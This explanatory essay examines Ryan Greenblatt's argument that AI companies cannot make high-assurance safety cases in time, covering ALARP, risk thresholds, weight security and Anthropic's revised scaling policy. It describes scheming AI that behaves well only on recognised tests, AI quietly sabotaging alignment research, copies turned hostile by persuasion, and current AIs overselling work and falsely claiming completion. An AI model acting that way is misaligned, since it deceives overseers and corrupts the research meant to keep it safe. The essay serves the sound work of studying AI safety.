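# Ryan Greenblatt's argument for marginal risk reduction over high-assurance AI safety cases

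## What a high-assurance safety case is and what Greenblatt claims

A safety case is a structured, auditable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore rigs write them for regulators, and since 2024 some researchers have proposed that AI companies write them for their most capable models. In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that this proposal would probably fail for the most dangerous systems if they arrived soon. He thought companies were unlikely to show that very powerful AI was safe, and unlikely to stop building it if they couldn't. He concluded that researchers should prepare for developers who are in a hurry and can devote few resources to safety.

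### The method and its origins

The nuclear industry was the first in Britain to use safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's spread to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following rules made developers think through how their own systems might fail.

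A safety case consists of an objective, such as keeping risk below some level; a scope, meaning the conditions of use under which the claim holds; arguments that the system meets the objective; and evidence for each step. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. A test that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence until the developer explains why it would have found a problem if there were one. British nuclear law enforces this burden, because a site needs a licence to operate and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case.

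In 2024 two papers set out how this might work for AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, and explained them by asking how one might show that a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability.** The robber is an infant who cannot walk. Testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, build safe stand-in tasks for each, train the model on those tasks, and show that it still fails.
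- **Control.** The robber is in jail. The developer assumes that the model is trying its best to do harm and shows that monitoring and restrictions would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The robber could take the diamond but would not. The developer shows that the model behaves as intended even where it has the means to do damage.
- **Deference.** A security firm vouches for the diamond. AI advisers, once they are at least as credible as human experts, judge whether other systems are safe.

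Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew stronger. Inability is the easiest argument to make, but it would be the first to fail, because a system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Clymer and colleagues rated their example arguments for practicality, strength and how well each would apply to very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

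The argument for using safety cases rests on ignorance about which rules would work. Buhl and colleagues argued that regulators could not yet write adequate rules for AI, that developers held most of the expertise, and that the few companies at the frontier could afford the paperwork. Writing the safety argument down would also expose gaps in it. They considered inability arguments feasible for the models of 2024, but said there was no established way to support other kinds of argument for more dangerous systems, partly because a model might change its behaviour under test. They expected that compelling cases for such systems would need research breakthroughs. Two of the method's main advocates had thus already accepted much of the technical difficulty on which Greenblatt relies. Greenblatt added a deadline and a prediction about what companies would do if they missed it.

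### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method's substance. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is decommissioned. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout, and testing before release is only one step. They argue that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as a check at deployment, showing that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Done badly, this becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

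The charge fits Clymer and colleagues, who wrote that they focused on deployment decisions, better than it fits Buhl and colleagues, who described a living document that starts during development. The engineers also dispute a remedy that Clymer and colleagues proposed, in which outside experts would write a "risk case" against the system for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), had considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them.

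The engineers see Greenblatt as a partial ally. Later in 2025 he urged companies to publish risk reports, which gather the evidence for and against danger without requiring the companies to conclude that their systems are safe. The engineers think the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather such evidence throughout development. If they are right, some of his complaint is about a poor version of the method. But correcting the method would not by itself supply the missing evidence about very powerful AI, which is what most of his argument concerns.

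### Thresholds and reasonable practicability

Greenblatt's version of the safety case depends on a single number. Established practice in Britain also uses numbers, but the legal duty is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the test from a 1949 court judgment. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No formula defines gross disproportion. For major hazards, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* has inspectors look for costs of at least ten times the benefit where the risk is close to unacceptable. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guide for its inspectors, treats whether the operator can afford the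 measure as irrelevant.

Numerical limits apply alongside this duty. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) treats a site's risk as unacceptable if the chance of an accident killing 100 or more people exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year. An operator can therefore do everything practicable and still run an unacceptable risk. ONR expects a new plant to meet the limits as a minimum. An existing plant that exceeds one may keep running only if the operator shows that nothing more is practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk soon. Otherwise, inspectors consider closing it. The armed forces apply a similar pair of tests. MOD's *Journey to ALARP* (2019) bars anyone from operating equipment until the responsible officials have declared its risks both tolerable and ALARP.

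Established practice therefore requires both a ceiling on risk and continued effort to reduce risk below it. Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for AI because extinction breaks the usual calculation of probability times severity. If the harm is infinite, even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else. But ALARP has the same problem. With an infinite harm, no cost of reducing the risk could be grossly disproportionate, and the only lawful course would be not to build the system, so somebody has to choose a finite level of risk that is worth running.

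### Where the 0.25% comes from

Greenblatt uses "high-assurance safety case" to mean a safety case for a very low level of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. His example is a total risk below 0.25% over the lifetime of an AI company. This total includes indirect routes to disaster, such as a thief running a stolen model or an AI sabotaging safety research assigned to it.

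The 0.25% figure is a moral judgement, which Greenblatt explains in a footnote. He asked what level of risk would make it roughly acceptable to go ahead without further delay if nobody were under pressure to hurry. He judged this by typical moral views, giving extra weight to people in developed countries because they hold more power. If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it means that more people die. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, as do about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries. The considerations on the other side are human control of the future, the disruption that AI would bring, and the deaths in an AI catastrophe, which he guessed would kill a bit less than half of people on average. On that guess, a 0.25% risk means expected deaths of about 0.12% of the population. This is less than one year's deaths by either measure, so the figure presumably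 also accounts for losses other than lives. He gave no formula and was sympathetic to a limit of 1%.

The 0.25% limit is not strict by the standards of nuclear regulation. Spread evenly over an illustrative company life of 20 years, it is about 1 in 8,000 a year, roughly twelve times the level that ONR's draft treats as unacceptable for accidents with 100 deaths. "High assurance" is demanding here mainly because so little is known about the systems, rather than because the permitted risk is small.

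Two further footnotes make the test stricter. In one, Greenblatt explains that the risk estimate should come from safety researchers whom the relevant companies and governments regard reasonably well. He names Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving of its British counterpart, and says his own estimate would also count. A company that satisfied only its own staff would therefore not meet the standard. In the other, he notes that if ten companies each used up a 0.25% risk budget, the world would face far more than 0.25% risk. He would prefer a single budget to cover the whole industry for all time, with companies trading shares of it.

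### What the companies had promised

Greenblatt thought that no company had clearly committed to anything of this kind as of January 2025, though Anthropic came closest. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk from its models, referred back to a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but he could not find that commitment anywhere else in the policy. The detailed commitments went only as far as the third of Anthropic's safety levels, below the level of the systems he was worried about, and a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

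Google DeepMind's framework described worrying capabilities and levels of security but put off committing to act on them. OpenAI's required the company to bring risk down to "medium" before deploying a model, without making clear how sure it had to be. Even so, many people had the impression that Anthropic in particular would pause if it could not ensure that risks were acceptably low, and Greenblatt wrote partly to correct that impression. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, had said in an interview that the company should pause in that case.

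### The argument

Greenblatt's argument concerns top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI), his term for a system that beats the best human experts at virtually all work that can be done remotely. He focuses on short timelines, in which a company builds and uses TEDAI within four years of January 2025. He assumes, without arguing for it, that such a system could be an existential danger.

*The case cannot be made in time.* Greenblatt puts the chance that a company succeeds below 20%. One obstacle is theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A company would very likely need SL5, the highest level on the research institute RAND's scale for weight security, which is meant to withstand the top operations of the most capable states. Another obstacle is scheming, in which a misaligned AI secretly pursues power while appearing to behave well. Greenblatt measures evidence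 on scheming by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Multiplying the existing odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, evidence with a ratio of 4 in favour of safety raises the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 6%.

*Companies will go ahead without it.* Every safety measure has a safety tax, which is the speed, money or usefulness that the developer gives up to adopt it. A pause long enough to complete a high-assurance case would last years, and Greenblatt thinks a company that paused that long could no longer compete at the frontier. He thinks political will, meaning how much a company or government will give up to reduce AI risk, would fall well short of what such a pause requires.

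Greenblatt claims that if developers will be rushed regardless of the evidence, research should focus more on making their systems somewhat safer or producing clear evidence of danger, and less on work that helps only if somebody completes a safety case.

The third claim depends on both of the others. If a company could finish the case in time, helping it would be among the most useful things a researcher could do. And if companies would stop without a case, the lack of one would keep people safe.

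Greenblatt also gives an opinion about what companies should do. In most short-timeline situations, he would not want a company to pause if it was notably more responsible than its rivals, because it could use its own powerful AI to reduce the danger from the others. He uses this to support his prediction, since he expects company leaders to reason the same way. But someone who believes that every company has a duty to stop can still expect none of them to, and the advice to researchers rests only on that expectation. The opinion also departs from British nuclear practice, because Greenblatt would let the company itself weigh risks from outside. Under ONR's guide, an operator may not count risks outside its own undertaking when it argues that its risk is ALARP, although the regulator may take them into account in its own decisions.

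Marginal risk reduction means lowering the chance of catastrophe from its current level, even if it stays far above an acceptable one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cheap precautions cut the risk from 20% to 15%. The remaining risk is still 60 times a 0.25% threshold, so the safety case fails. But the precautions remove five percentage points of risk, 20 times as much as a project that brings a company from 0.5% to 0.25% and passes. A British inspector who found these risks at an industrial plant would insist on the precautions unless their cost was grossly disproportionate, and would then class the remaining 15% as unacceptable and consider closing the plant. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that any government would do the equivalent to an AI company in time.

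## Why he thinks the case cannot be made in time

Greenblatt puts the chance that a company completes a high-assurance safety case at under 20%, given that it builds and uses TEDAI by the end of 2028. The case would have to cover every model able to threaten humanity, including those that came before TEDAI, as well as people, particularly insiders, who might use AI labour to seize power. He bases his estimate mainly on theft and scheming, and on his doubt that earlier AI systems could speed up the work enough. The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, but he gives enough numbers to test it.

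### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards, so the developer has to argue that theft is unlikely or would do little harm. TEDAI would be an obvious target for the most capable states, so Greenblatt thinks the company would need SL5. He thinks no company is likely to reach it within four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity. RAND's researchers, who defined the security levels in a 2024 report, judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

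Greenblatt accepts that a company could manage with weaker security if stealing the model took an adversary more time and money than training its own, if a thief would gain little from it, or if fear of American retaliation deterred theft. He also accepts that theft by a foreign state is not itself an existential catastrophe, but matters because it raises the risk of one. If theft added five percentage points of existential risk, for example, a company with a 0.25% limit on that risk would have to keep the chance of theft below 5%, even if theft were the only source of risk.

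The same calculation weakens his claim that a safety case for 5% risk would probably still need SL5. If theft adds five percentage points of risk, a company whose weights were certain to be stolen would only just reach a 5% limit. His claim holds if theft is much more dangerous than that, or if other risks already use up most of the 5%, but he argues for neither. The need for SL5 is much better supported at a 0.25% limit.

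### The odds of scheming

Greenblatt starts from an estimate he gave in another January 2025 essay, *How will we update about scheming?*, where he put the chance that TEDAI would be scheming at about 25%, or odds of 3 to 1 in favour of safety. To lower that estimate to 0.25%, or odds of 399 to 1, a company needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 399 ÷ 3, or 133.

He considers evidence from the model's architecture (especially how much it can reason without writing its reasoning down), from "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them), and from how AI systems behave. If all of it looked favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate to around 3%, but he thinks this is only about 15% likely. Even then the odds of safety would be about 32 to 1, and the company would still need to multiply them by about 12 (he writes 13).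 A tenfold improvement would fall just short, leaving a risk of 0.31%.

Many researchers start from a lower estimate than Greenblatt's 25%. He argues that even people two to four times more optimistic should not expect to rule out scheming with confidence. The table gives the likelihood ratio a company would need for three limits, starting from his 25%, an estimate four times lower, and his favourable case.

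| Highest acceptable risk | Starting from 25% | Starting from 6.25% | Starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 133 | 27 | 12 |
| 1% | 33 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 1.3 | already met |

Greenblatt thought control measures, which limit what a misaligned AI could do, had about a 60% chance of providing a tenfold update without being too burdensome, and about a 75% chance of providing a fourfold one. He thought other breakthroughs of that size were unlikely within four years. He considered it possible but very unlikely that researchers would fully reverse engineer a model into terms people can understand. He thought simpler ways of reading a model's internal states might help a lot, but it would be hard to tell whether they worked, because it is difficult to build a test case that resembles a real schemer.

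Given these numbers, "under 20%" seems a generous upper bound. If the favourable evidence and the tenfold update are independent, the chance of getting both is 15% × 60%, or 9%. Even with both, the company would be slightly over the 0.25% limit, and it would also need SL5. Other routes to success, such as stronger evidence than he expects, would have to be quite likely to bring the total near 20%.

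The choice of risk limit matters more than Greenblatt suggests. At 1%, his favourable case needs only a fourfold update, but that case is itself unlikely. At 5%, a tenfold update would be enough without any favourable evidence, because it would reduce the risk from 25% to about 3%, and he thinks an update of that size is more likely than not to be feasible. He says his arguments apply with "relatively less force" at higher limits, but on his own figures scheming is no longer the main obstacle at 5%. His argument at that limit depends on his claim about SL5, which is also weakest there.

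He also calculates as if every schemer would cause an existential catastrophe. The risk from scheming is the chance that the AI is a schemer multiplied by the chance that a schemer causes such a catastrophe. If half of schemers would cause one, a company could accept a 0.5% chance of scheming, and the ratio it needs would fall from 133 to 66. If only one in ten would, the ratio would fall to 13, and the favourable case would already be nearly good enough.

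There is some reason to expect schemers to fail. Greenblatt later recalled predicting that about two-thirds of any schemers among weaker AI systems would be inept at it. This is less reassuring for TEDAI, which by definition outperforms human experts. A company would also have to avoid counting its safeguards twice. If nine in ten schemers fail because monitoring stops them, the company can't lower its risk estimate again for control. The 0.25% also has to cover theft, human power grabs and other kinds of misalignment, so the true requirement for scheming is stricter.

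A system may also be safe without anyone being able to tell. Greenblatt argues that an 80% chance of safety is much easier to reach than near-certainty of safety in 80% of possible worlds. By his figures, the risk is 25% overall, and the evidence would bring his estimate down to 3% in 15% of worlds. His estimate in the remaining worlds must then average about 29%. Most of those worlds are safe, but a company in one of them would know little more than it did at the start. A safety case also has to persuade auditors on paper, which he expects to be much harder than persuading one expert who has spent a long time with the evidence.

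### What happened to the evidence

Good behaviour is evidence of safety only if a schemer would have behaved worse. Suppose a safe model passes every test, while a schemer passes every test it recognises as a test but only a tenth of the others. If the schemer never recognises a test, each pass is 10 times as likely from a safe model as from a schemer. That ratio falls to 1.8 if the schemer recognises half the tests, and to 1.04 if it recognises 96%, when a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

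By late 2026 leading models often suspected they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion makes good results much less informative, and good results were part of what Greenblatt's favourable case required. The figure does not translate directly into a ratio of 1.04, because considering the possibility of a test is weaker than recognising one. Suspicion is also not a sign of scheming, since a well-behaved model can notice a test too.

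Evidence about architecture has been more mixed. In a 2026 exchange with other researchers, Greenblatt said he had become less worried about scheming before AI research is fully automated. AI had advanced faster than he expected with existing methods, so he thought developers were less likely to switch to designs that reason at length without showing it. The Security Institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which somewhat weakens this reassurance.

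The absence of obvious schemers among the models of 2026 should change his estimate for TEDAI very little, because he had put only about a 2% chance on scheming in models of roughly that ability. Overall, he thought by then that the technical problem looked easier at any given level of capability, but that companies were handling it worse than he had expected.

### Help from earlier AI systems

Four years might be enough if AI systems did much of the safety work themselves. Greenblatt tested this with what he considered quite optimistic assumptions. Before TEDAI, a company might have a year with AI that triples the rate of research labour, then a year with AI that multiplies it by ten. The first year would add two extra years of work and the second nine. He halved these eleven years to allow for delays in putting the systems to use, safety taxes, and the difficulty of speeding up safety work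 in particular, which left 5.5 extra research-years, rounded to six.

Added to the original four, this more than doubles the time available. But about five-sixths of the gain comes from the tenfold systems, and a company that relies on them has to show that they are not sabotaging the work. Greenblatt put the chance that TEDAI would scheme at 25%, and thought the chance for these systems was probably more than a quarter of that, or above about 6%. If so, they would need their own likelihood ratio of at least 27. He thought their safety case might even be harder to make than TEDAI's, because the company would have had little AI help in preparing it. Running them without a safety case and using their work to justify TEDAI wouldn't count, because the company would already have taken the risk of running them.

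The AI that triples the rate of labour is easier to trust, but it provides only one of the six extra years. Greenblatt's private estimate in October 2024 was a scheming risk of about 4% for systems at that level, which is still 16 times the risk limit for the whole company.

In early 2025, he described on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, how AI systems might sabotage a company's safety research. They would do useful work and avoid aggressive moves while quietly corrupting alignment experiments and their results, and the company would believe that the research was going well.

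AI labour can also fall short when the AIs are not plotting anything. In the Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt wrote that AI systems oversell their work, leave out problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He saw this mostly on larger and harder tasks. This behaviour is a serious weakness in safety research, where results are often hard to check. He did not think the systems of the time were aligned well enough to automate alignment research.

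Developers can train AI to do capabilities research more easily than safety research. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt explained that a developer can set an AI small research problems, such as training a model to a given standard faster, and score the results automatically. Training on many such problems should make the AI better at real capabilities research. Few questions about whether a model is secretly scheming can be scored this way. If this difference holds, AI help may speed up progress towards TEDAI more than progress towards the safety case, and halving the benefit may not have been pessimistic enough.

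### Clymer's chain of trust

Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper sorted safety arguments into four kinds, is more hopeful about handing the work to AI. He thinks a developer could be more than 90% confident that a superintelligence is safe, and perhaps more than 95% if it had a couple of years for careful research. His argument is a stepwise version of deference.

The developer first tests an AI system on some set of tasks. The developer then argues that the system is not faking good behaviour under test, that nobody has hijacked it, and that its good behaviour will carry over to a wider set of tasks, including building a successor and judging which tasks the successor can be trusted with. The successor does the same for the next system, and so on up to superintelligence. People would not need to understand why the last system was safe, as long as they had set up the first one correctly and each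 system had judged the next one well.

The chain moves the problem of scheming to an earlier and weaker system, where the danger is smaller, but does not remove it, because a schemer at the start could vouch for other schemers at every later step. If the first system carried Greenblatt's 4% risk, confidence in the whole chain could not exceed 96%, which is close to Clymer's upper figure. Errors would also accumulate. If ten handovers were independent and each 99% reliable, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. To keep the total risk to 0.25%, each of the ten could fail no more than about once in 4,000 times.

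Clymer thinks companies can already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but he does not expect them to do so against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. Scientists have little agreement on how to justify the safety of such systems, and developers cannot learn by building many AIs capable of taking over and seeing which ones do. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree less than they seem to. A 90% chance of safety would be a great achievement by Greenblatt's standards, but it would still leave 40 times the risk that his example permits.

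### How soon the deadline might come

All of this depends on TEDAI arriving by the end of 2028, which Greenblatt has never thought the most likely outcome. In early 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that there was about a 25% chance of AI able to automate AI research within four years, and about 50% within eight. That August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he roughly halved his estimate of the chance of full automation within three years. In spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate for full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

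By the summer of 2026, his median forecast, as he told Patel, was around 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. TEDAI probably falls between the two, since it has to beat experts only at remote work. Based on his forecast, companies will more likely than not have longer than four years.

Extra years would give a company more time to build secure facilities and study weaker models, but they would help less with the last stage. Greenblatt expects AI to go from automating AI research to beating humans at every job within about a year, and his median guess is that AI would advance as much in that year as it would in four or five years at the earlier pace. Whenever that stage begins, researchers would have only months to examine the systems that most resemble TEDAI.

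Other forecasters expect it sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, had access to internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

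Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate without it. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

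Greenblatt's multipliers measure research labour, whereas METR's measure the pace of progress. Progress rises by less than labour does, because experiments also need computing power. A 1.7-fold gain in progress could therefore mean that Anthropic was already getting close to systems that triple research labour, at about the time Greenblatt's optimistic schedule called for them. But that schedule also allowed a full year with systems that multiply research labour tenfold, which were to supply most of the extra research. Companies may not get that year if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

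## Whether a missing safety case would stop a company

By December 2026, there was some early evidence about Greenblatt's prediction that companies would go ahead without a high-assurance safety case. Anthropic had withdrawn what many people took to be a promise to pause, and had later delayed a model's training in order to make the model safer.

### Why he expects companies to go ahead

Greenblatt's main reason is that rivals would overtake a company during a pause of many years, unless something stopped them too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agrees that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he argues that this is far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international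 deal.

Greenblatt expects competition to limit smaller sacrifices for safety too. Unless a company has a huge lead, he thinks it will delay only briefly and spend only a small or moderate share of its resources on safety.

Greenblatt also pointed out that a company that meant to pause could have explained its policy clearly and asked its employees to hold it to that policy. None had done so by January 2025, and few had even said that slowing down might ever be good. He thought strong government action unlikely, because officials would have to adopt his view of the danger quickly and then act aggressively. Clear evidence of misalignment might persuade them, but he doubted they would respond fast enough.

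Greenblatt thinks a company would probably continue even if it believed it was imposing a 5% existential risk every year, or about 40% over ten years. But if leaders, and possibly employees, put the risk above 50%, he expects that at least some companies would stop and concentrate on convincing others of the danger. It might take something like AIs caught trying to escape, a next model that was clearly far beyond human ability, and no plausible fix to convince them the risk was that high. His example of a safety case fails at 0.25%, so across a 200-fold range of risk, from 0.25% to 50%, a company cannot show that its AI is safe but probably continues anyway.

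Greenblatt thinks a notably responsible company should often carry on, and RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated this kind of reasoning with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the company moves quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. Stopping would be the better choice only if it had a more than even chance of making everyone else stop too, assuming that a universal stop would remove the risk.

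The weakness in this reasoning is that every company can use it, and they can't all be the safest. It also treats the speed of the race as fixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he does not think the trade-off is a good one. This objection counts more against Greenblatt's advice to companies than against his prediction, since leaders may act on the argument even if it is bad.

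### Risk reports and the burden of proof

Greenblatt preferred risk reports because he expected companies to proceed without good safety cases. A risk report would contain everything significant that the company knew about its current and near-future catastrophic risk, including whether the company had kept its safety commitments, any incidents in which models misbehaved or security failed, employees' views of what was coming, and the risks that nobody had enough evidence to rule out. It would not have to include an estimate of how high the risk was.

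Publicly named outside experts with no conflict of interest would check the report, ask for missing information and publish their own comments on the risk. The company could follow a published redaction policy to remove trade secrets that have little bearing on risk, and perhaps also very dangerous technical information. The reviewers would see what it had removed and say whether the redactions hid key evidence. Ideally, outsiders would write the report themselves, working inside the company with the same access as employees.

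This would be expensive, so Greenblatt was sympathetic to requiring the full version only once AI made algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could do some entry-level technical jobs. He wanted companies to start pilots straight away. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7 times by October 2026, which suggests that the company had probably reached that point.

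Greenblatt himself raises the main objection, which is that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and a risk report seems to excuse them from doing so. The evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide bad results or avoid looking for them. The same evidence can make stopping sound sensible if the public hears that a company cannot show its AI is safe, and going ahead sound sensible if it hears that there is no proof of danger. An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of researchers' views, would put the burden of proof on developers because they are the ones who want to release systems that may be unsafe.

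Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he doubts that insisting on it would achieve much. He expects them to produce bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. He still wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise. He thinks outsiders should then say that the situation is unacceptable.

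These concessions answer much of the objection, provided that companies make the admission. But if they don't, and the evidence remains inconclusive, a risk report is less useful to campaigners than a safety case that has visibly failed.

### Whether writing a safety case biases its authors

Greenblatt also worries that researchers who have to write a safety case will look for reasons to think the model is safe. He expects this to be worse when the company wouldn't stop anyway and wants to look good.

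Clymer reported a different experience in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Thinking about safety cases had taught him how an AI might, on rare occasions, be persuaded by an argument to turn against people, then repeat the argument to its other copies until they were all hostile. Testers could easily miss something so rare. Trying to rule it out led him to think that developers would need a varied set of models unlikely to share the same flaw. Few people were working on this. He still prefers risk reports for now, because they take less work and restrict development less. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's site doubted that changing the name to "risk report" would make authors more candid.

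Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's RSP, describes seeing both effects in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He worked on a report explaining why the company's safeguards met its own standard, and found that collecting the information in one place helped show the biggest weaknesses. Later, when colleagues discussed changing a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. But he also felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the next set of dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result.

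Karnofsky's account suggests that the bias comes mainly from what happens if the argument fails. Unlike Clymer, Anthropic had a product that depended on its conclusions, and a risk report that could halt its business would create the same pressure as a safety case. Removing that consequence makes it easier to be honest, but it also removes the mechanism that was supposed to stop the company.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

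Anthropic removed the consequence on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its RSP. Earlier versions had specified the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require, which implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 turned this into recommendations for the whole industry, under which developers would have to make a case to governments that their risks were low. Anthropic itself promised to publish a Roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports covering all its models, including those it used only internally.

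The policy requires outside review only at a very high level of capability, though Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic was already arranging some. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has thus adopted a version of the document Greenblatt preferred, and now recommends that governments enforce safety cases.

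Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after Greenblatt's essay. He does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The old RSP seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers at capability levels that Anthropic's leaders thought the company might well reach within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to provide that protection without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the use of its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

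Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out its models giving novices meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and switched on stronger protections. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in this position would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

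The episode supports Greenblatt's prediction about pausing, but it also shows that a missing safety argument can change what a company does. Anthropic acted because it could not show that the risk was low, without waiting for proof that it was high. It was able to act because the protections, unlike a pause, were practical to adopt.

The same policy did change how Anthropic handled jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden help from a model. Researchers developed classifiers to block dangerous requests, largely because of pressure from the RSP. Staff across the company then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get business partners to use the classifiers too. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the RSP. He concluded that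 such policies work best when their goals are ambitious but achievable.

A critic who commented on the post disputed even this success, and thought that someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work. The critic admitted spending only about five hours on the question. The critic's more serious complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise. According to the critic, its employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and had dismissed the critic's warnings that security against states was unachievable.

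Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people this impression, but says the policy always allowed for revision. Either way, Anthropic dropped the closest thing it had to a promise to pause before that commitment could force it to pause. This is the strongest evidence so far for Greenblatt's prediction, though no company has yet faced the decision with TEDAI itself.

### The slowdown of late 2026

Greenblatt's description of what companies were willing to say in public became outdated in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that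 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably.

Companies were therefore more interested in slowing down together than Greenblatt had found them to be in 2025, which weakens his evidence against coordination. But this is little evidence that any of them would stop alone, since the July statement describes intense competitive pressure not to.

Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own, without an incident prompting it. In a passage from November that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. So it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter wondered whether the delay was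 just a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower.

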